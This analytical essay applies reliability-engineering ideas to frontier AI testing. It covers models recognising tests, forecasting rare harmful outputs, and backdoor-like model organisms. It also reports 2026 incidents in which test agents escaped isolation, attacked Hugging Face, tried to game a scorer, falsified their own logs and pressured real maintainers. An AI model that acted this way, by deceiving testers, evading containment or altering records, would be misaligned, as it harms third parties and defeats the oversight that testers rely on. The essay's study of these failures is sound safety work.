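AI has a large advantage over steel here. Every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is identical, so a test of one copy applies to all of them. This matches the case of steel beams with a correlation of 1, in which testing one beam was as good as testing them all. Weights also don't rust or crack, and researchers can throw away a copy that a test has altered.

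But people use a system that combines the weights with standing instructions, tools, filters and the software that runs the model, and a change to any of these can change the system's behaviour.

Williams and colleagues found this when they checked their forecasts. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. One type of misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

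Misbehaviour rates also drifted after release. The typical rate varied more while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during that time, which may explain part of the drift.

A test can also mislead if testers fail to elicit everything a model can do. This is like a bridge test in which the true load is lower than the engineers calculated, except that AI testers have no good estimate of their usual error. In the earlier example of a sixfold buffer, a model became dangerous at a score of 80, scores rose by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute, and the test triggered at 54. If users find better prompts and tools that add 15 points, a model that scored 54 in the test performs at 69 in use, which is 1.1 doublings from danger. The buffer has then shrunk from sixfold to about 2.1-fold, less than the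 fourfold interval between tests.

Later training or new tools can have the same effect even if the original test was perfect. An engineer who cut a new opening in a pressure vessel would want to test it again, and AI developers can likewise retest a model after each substantial change. They can't do this once they have published the model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it without telling them. Before publishing, they would have to test the most dangerous version they think others could make.

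### Tests that resemble use

A bridge bends the same way under a test lorry as under an ordinary one, but a language model may behave differently in a test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it identified 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests as tests, largely from obvious features of their format. It classified only about 5 percent of real conversations as tests.

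A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in it, but the possibility that it does can make a pass much less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a test would expose such a flaw nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose a flawed model would recognise the test half the time, and behave well whenever it did. A pass then reduces the chance only to about 6 percent. If the flawed model would recognise the test 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at almost 10 percent.

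*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) describes how developers could make this problem worse. Joe Rogero, who used to assess risks for the oil company ExxonMobil, wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. People notice an evident failure, such as a car's flat tyre, during normal operation. A hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre or a stuck emergency valve, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part.

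A proof test can reveal a hidden weakness while it is still easy to fix. A test that catches a model deceiving its trainers does the same. But if the developer then trains the model to pass that test, the model may become more honest, or it may become better at deceiving the testers, which would hide the failure again. Developers can limit this danger by keeping some tests out of training and using them only as checks.

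Testers can also build tests by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the real ones. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates of misbehaviour.

This is harder for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests to other computers. If an unreleased model acted on live systems during a test, it could cause the harm that the developer wanted to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a third model shown one real record and one imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network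 services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the third model couldn't tell the two apart.

Tests built from ordinary conversations are realistic, but they seldom put a model under severe pressure, so they are more like a day of normal traffic on a bridge than a proof load. Developers can write scenarios with much stronger temptations, but an extreme scenario may be easier for the model to recognise as a test, a trade-off between severity and realism that bridge engineers don't face.

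### New kinds of failure

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, gives an extreme example of a threshold in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Suppose physicists fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of that yield, and then one with a fifth, would not help them. If ignition begins only above some critical yield, every test below it will pass and the first test above it will ignite the atmosphere.

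Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried about igniting the atmosphere and used calculations to address that concern. According to Rogero, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million.

A small bomb would still have been useful to physicists who measured it carefully. If its temperature had matched their theory, they could have been more confident in their calculation for the larger one. Byrnes makes the same point about engineering in general, where the best practice is to collect large amounts of test data and compare them with a detailed model of how the system works. Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation only on Earth, but they understood it well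 enough to predict how it would behave in flight, and it worked the first time.

AI researchers have no comparably detailed theory of how a model will behave in conditions unlike those it was tested in. Byrnes compares a language model to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry track but may fail completely in cold rain. The TGN1412 trial had a similar problem, because the monkeys lacked the immune reaction that harmed the men.

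The ability to recognise tests is a plausible example in AI. A model has to be able to tell a test from real use before it can behave well only in tests. A more capable model might do this, so the failure could first appear between the models a developer has tested and the threshold. Tests would also be less likely to detect this failure, because the model would behave well in them.

In posts from 2021 and 2022 that Byrnes quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI predicted that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made, and imagined hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each application and which errors would be acceptable.

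Developers have since done some of this. One commenter on Byrnes's essay observes that long specifications of behaviour are a large part of safety work on current chatbots. Byrnes calls engineering practice the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but objects that nobody knows how to apply it to an AI that could found and run companies in industries that don't exist yet. Achiam's approach is therefore most convincing for systems with limited jobs, and the disagreement is largely about how far future systems will go beyond that.

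The premise is most plausible if AI improves gradually, because developers may then see mild versions of a failure before a severe one. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects continuous improvement without discrete steps. But he also concludes that there will be no buffer between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes work. Gradual progress could therefore make the next model easier to predict but still leave developers little time to act on the prediction.

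Byrnes replies that however gradual progress is, AI systems will at some point have their first opportunity to take power irreversibly, and no safe test can fully reproduce that. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise argues that developers can't wait to observe severe harm in the world before deciding how to prevent it. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is more hopeful. Its author doubts that researchers will understand AI deeply in time, but thinks a good outcome is likely without that understanding.

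Byrnes's bomb is a decisive counterexample for failures that give no early sign. But many language model failures do give an early sign, because a model that almost always behaves well will occasionally misbehave if asked often enough. Researchers can measure these rare failures and extrapolate from them.

### Forecasting rare failures

The simplest forecast needs no theory of how a model works. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of every other time. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure probability that is still plausible after n passes, at 95 percent confidence, a developer sets this chance equal to 0.05:

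(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Engineers have long applied statistics to software tests in this way, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997) for the European Space Agency. Williams and colleagues set 0.003 percent as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which equals the bound on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure.

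Using this bound is like judging a steel beam only by whether it survives, and it takes many tests for the same reason. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.003 percent means 30,000 failures a day, and even one is too many if it is catastrophic. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that the chance of any failure in N uses is at most 5 percent. The failure probability per use must then be below about 0.05/N. Setting the bound, 3/n, equal to this gives n = 60N, so the developer would need 60 times as many tests as uses, all without a failure.

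The calculation also requires the developer to test the model that people will use, in situations drawn at random from those it will encounter. The calculation doesn't need a scale of difficulty or a link between hard tests and easy ones, but it covers only situations that could have come up in the tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model could pass a billion tests in 2026. Hilton therefore thinks methods that examine the inside of a model are more promising for such cases.

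Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes a test may fail it on another attempt, and a single pass doesn't show how likely that is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model gave only the answer it rated most likely at each step, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

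#### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. The worst query in a larger set is usually riskier. They found that if p is the probability for the worst of n queries, −log p falls roughly as a power of n.

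Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the unwanted behavior with a probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. The developer has tested no query with a risk above 1 in 10,000, but can expect users who send 100,000 queries to find one that produces the behavior about once in every 60 attempts.

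The calculation, like a Southwell plot, turns a curve into a straight line and extends it. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries with at least that score against the score. They fit a straight line to the ten highest-scoring queries. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, gives a reason to expect these points to lie roughly on a straight line.

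To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set, mostly by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

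Across all settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

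In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Their average error was 0.05, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to its behavior in real work.

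These are good results for extrapolating a hundredfold, but they depend on several of the five premises. Jones and colleagues assume that the model in use is the one they tested, and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. They don't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They measure queries on a common scale, the probability of misbehaviour, and don't need to assume that passing hard tests implies passing easy ones. But they need a limited version of the premise about new failures, because the worst query in 90,000 must continue the pattern set by the worst few in 900. If one user in 50,000 discovers a different kind of trick, extending the straight line won't predict it.

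The forecasts also concern a fixed model, with more people asking it more questions. A safety buffer has to cover the step from today's model to a more capable one, which is much larger. To forecast the effects of that step, developers would have to find a similar regularity across models and check that it still held as the models approached the threshold.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their reworded requests. They used 30 percent of the 7,725 versions to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were reliable even though a single rewording could change the risk enormously. This suggests that a model can be erratic from one request to the next and still be predictable over thousands of them. But they split the versions at random, so nearly every version in the remaining 70 percent closely resembled some of those used to make the prediction, and wholly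 new requests would be a harder test.

#### Weakening the model on purpose

Estimating a very small probability of failure by repeated sampling can take many thousands of answers to each query. Researchers can reduce the number of answers needed by using a less safe version of the same model, in which failures are common. This is a little like proof testing steel in the cold, where smaller cracks cause it to break.

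Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They weight each answer by how probable it is in the original model relative to the altered one. If an answer is 1,000 times less likely in the original, it counts for a thousandth as much. This gave about the same estimates as brute force while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the original model with a version that has lost most of its tendency to refuse. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model. Suppose an equal blend complies 10 percent of the time, and a blend that is three-quarters original complies 1 percent of the time. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.1 percent for the original model.

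Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, using requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method identified which requests the model would answer within 100,000 attempts as accurately as brute force did, using up to 30 times fewer responses. They found the straight line by experiment, without a theory to explain it, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

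## Testing AI systems until they fail

Weakening a model to bring out its rare failures is close to destructive testing. The next step is to make the model fail outright in a setting where the failure does no harm.

Because copies of a model are identical, a weakness in one is in all of them, and the developer loses nothing by making one fail. The developer can also go back to the moment before the failure, change one sentence of the instructions and run the model again. The Comet investigators would have learned a great deal if they could have restored G-ALYU's fuselage perfectly and repeated the test without the wing loads.

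Having identical copies is a disadvantage once a model is in use, because a flaw the developer overlooks reaches every user at once, whereas a cylinder maker who overlooks one weak cylinder has only that cylinder burst.

Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently because their instructions, tools and surroundings differ. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it while working on the same cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. If the bare model misbehaved in 1 run in 50, the same weights inside ChatGPT might misbehave in fewer than 1 in 5,000. A failure in one copy shows that every copy can fail that way, but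 the failure rate applies only to the set-up in which the developer measured it.

### Making a model as dangerous as possible

In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss, which would let anyone retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried, before the release, to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. The hypothetical attacker had skilled staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and could retrain gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch.

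The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared both versions with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. They also compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese developers.

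| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on three; about level on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |

Even after the training, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In the hardest cybersecurity tests, which imitate a whole computer network, every model scored zero unless it received hints. On professional-level competition problems, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but making them on a live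 system would risk detection.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was looking for the worst case, but as in Boeing's 787 test, the model stayed below the threshold even in the hardest test applied, so nobody learned how much more it would have taken to cross it. In biology the margin may have been small. The retrained model was roughly level with o3, and by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

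Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed some of the model's potential because their training sets were small and their tools simple. Such an underestimate matters more for published weights than for a pressure vessel. The owner of a vessel can lower its working pressure if a better analysis reveals a problem, but OpenAI can't take back the weights when somebody invents a better way to retrain them.

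OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which is an error on the side of caution. But small additions can accumulate. If each of ten new open models scores 3 points more than the best existing one, no single release looks important, yet together they raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability, and recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

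Open models have since moved closer to the leading closed ones. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models were about as good at cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays this small, open models could match Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, in the first half of 2027. The same test might then push a model past a threshold, and the developer would have to keep the result from getting out.

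### Models with deliberate faults

AI researchers train small models to have a particular fault, much as the Oak Ridge engineers made cracks in their vessels. The researchers can then study how the fault arises and whether their methods detect it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

One fault they have reproduced appeared unexpectedly in a large model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending that AI enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions.

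Turner, Soligo and colleagues built smaller stand-ins in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and then asked them about other subjects. Earlier small versions had given coherent answers only 67 percent of the time, which made it hard to tell misaligned answers from confused ones. The best of the new models were coherent 99 percent of the time, and up to 40 percent of their answers were misaligned. The misalignment appeared in three families of models and at many sizes, including a model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

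The kind of failure therefore carries over well between small and large models. This is the first requirement for a stand-in, and the TGN1412 trial did not meet it, because the monkeys did not react as the human volunteers did. The failure rate is much less likely to carry over. The 40 percent rate in a small model and the 20 percent rate in GPT-4o came from different training data, and a developer could not have predicted either from the other. Researchers also knew what to look for in the small models because a large one had already failed. They have much less reason to expect small models to reveal a failure that no large model has shown.

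A planted fault may also differ from a natural one, as a sawn crack differs from one that grew. *The model organism lottery*, a study cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026), found that how researchers train a model with a planted fault strongly affects how well they can interpret it. A detection method that works on planted faults could therefore miss faults that arise in ordinary training.

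Developers already use evidence of this general type. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to believe that the company has not missed severe and pervasive misalignment in its models. One is its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". Anthropic concludes from this experience only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", which seems the right weight to give the evidence. It also names the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

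A small faulty model is safe to study for much the same reason that engineers test pressure vessels with water instead of gas, because a failure does little damage. Water stresses the steel exactly as gas at the same pressure would, so the engineer loses very little by using it. But a researcher who replaces a capable model with a weak one changes what is being tested. To learn how a highly capable model fails, someone eventually has to run one and isolate it to prevent harm.

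### The tests of July 2026

OpenAI relied on isolation in July 2026, when it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use a given flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran several with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another.

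METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They believed it would check how they had obtained the string. According to OpenAI, the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

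Most of the activity came from one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. But some agents that found the message board recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part. Agents with the same weights can behave quite differently after reading different messages, which is another reason to repeat a test many times before concluding that a model would never do something.

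In its test the same month, by contrast, AISI deliberately left the internet connected and turned off some of the models' safeguards, because it wanted to measure what they could do under permissive conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

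Isolation can also fail through an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The fourth, from January 2026, was in records that this search had missed. A much broader search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

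| Test | Internet connection | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Break-in at Hugging Face and theft of some private data |
| AISI, July 2026 | Left open on purpose | Attempts to deceive and attack real people, with no resulting harm |
| Anthropic, four cases | Left open by mistake | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |

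Only OpenAI's agents got past a barrier meant to contain them. The other cases are evidence of how careful the testers were more than of the limits of isolation.

Some tasks in both the OpenAI and AISI tests also had no apparent solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had configured its tasks incorrectly and said that this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. Both organisations set out to measure capability, but giving persistent agents these tasks also tested their conduct severely, without the protection that such a test needs.

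OpenAI's agents also tried to interfere with the evidence. METR found that they had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records it examined contained some falsified output. The falsifications it saw were small trials, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, unlike a steel vessel in a pressure test, an AI system may be able to alter its own test readings, so testers who break one on purpose need records that it can't reach.

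#### Replaying the attack

AISI could investigate its incident in a way that no bridge engineer could, by recreating the situation in a simulation and running it repeatedly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these runs Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This might suggest that the original attack was an honest misunderstanding, and that the model would have behaved well if it had known the people were real.

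The replays count against that explanation. AISI found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, if they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

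This is good advice, because a tester who dismissed every failure of this kind would learn nothing from breaking models in simulations. But the evidence is incomplete, because the people in the replays were simulated and the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. The researchers could only resolve this by exposing real people to the attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behavior had improved.

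### Whether isolation can keep failures harmless

As with proof tests, testing is worthwhile only if a failure in the test causes a much smaller loss than one in use. Let q be the chance that a failure escapes from the test and does as much harm as it would in use. If the developer's other losses are comparatively small, q is roughly c_t / c_s, the ratio of the loss from a failure in the test to the loss from one in use. Testing is then better than releasing the model untested if q is lower than the chance that a flawed model would do the same harm after release. That chance may be high for a model with millions of users, so even mediocre isolation could be good enough.

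A developer can also decide not to build the model, and that comparison is much stricter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw, and that the test would always reveal it. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as doing without the model. The test gives a 90 percent chance of a usable model and a chance of 0.1 × q of catastrophe, so it is worth running only if

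0.9 > 0.1 × q × 10,000.

Therefore, q must be below 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. If the catastrophe were a million times as bad as doing without the model, q would have to be below about 1 in 110,000.

The harm in July was far smaller than that, but some of it fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the test. A developer that counted only its own losses would underestimate c_t.

#### The case for better isolation

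OpenAI can reasonably argue that it can lower q. Its agents ran without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, and without the monitors that read the reasoning of many of its other models. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That calculation may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation with this kind of behaviour in mind.

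There was also plenty of warning. Agents had first tried to leave one another messages during training in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity late that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what it meant. The company now has a stop criterion, like those bridge engineers set before a load test, that would have been useful in May. It expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

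OpenAI is also separating its systems so that agents that get past one barrier don't reach the internet or other internal networks. AISI has tightened its test environment, on the principle that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. When testing how a model behaves, testers can go further and simulate everyone the model might harm. AISI did this in September, so the attacks it measured put nobody outside the simulation at risk. It found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

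#### The case that isolation must eventually fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that isolation will not keep working. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say developers can learn from their mistakes only before an AI is able to defeat humanity. Beyond some level of capability, they argue, an AI that wanted to escape would find a way its builders had not thought of, and nobody would get a second attempt. On this view, q rises towards 1 just as the harm becomes unlimited, so no test of such an AI can be worth running.

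Events in July lend this some support. OpenAI had tested the environment that was supposed to contain its agents. On July 5 its staff began closing the routes they knew about, and by July 8 the agents had found new ones. An isolated model still has to pass its results to somebody, so it could get out through people however good the computer security is. Testers may not know how much a model has learned about them. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its test environments worked out the institute's name and who one of its staff was, despite measures meant to prevent this.

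The agents' success against one poorly monitored system doesn't show that they could have defeated a much stronger one, let alone every possible one. Developers can disconnect computers from all networks, limit what a model may send out and have separate teams check it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't identify the level of capability at which all such measures would fail, and nobody else has measured it. Their argument therefore can't show that testing the next model is too dangerous.

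But supporters of isolation have the same gap in their knowledge, and it weakens their position more. The test environment is a structure, and a model trying to get out is a load on it. If the environment holds one model, the developer learns only that it was strong enough for that model in that attempt. The next model will probably apply a heavier load. Developers turned to destructive tests partly to avoid relying on an unmeasured margin, but isolation makes them rely on one again. Testing the environment until it fails is a good idea with weaker models, but doing so with a model that could cause a catastrophe would mean letting it escape, which everyone wants to avoid.

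Isolation is easily good enough for small models with deliberate faults and for open models like those of 2025, and developers should break many more of them. The case is less clear for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all disclosed within about two weeks that tests had reached real organisations. Given that record, no developer could credibly claim a q below 1 in 1,100 for a model able to cause a catastrophe, though better isolation might eventually justify the claim.

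Ajeya Cotra, another of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This is another reason to build the stronger isolation before a test needs it. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, then began checking its safeguards in smaller runs. This is more cautious than starting the large run at once, but the smaller runs will show how well the safeguards hold a large model only if small and large models strain them in the same way.
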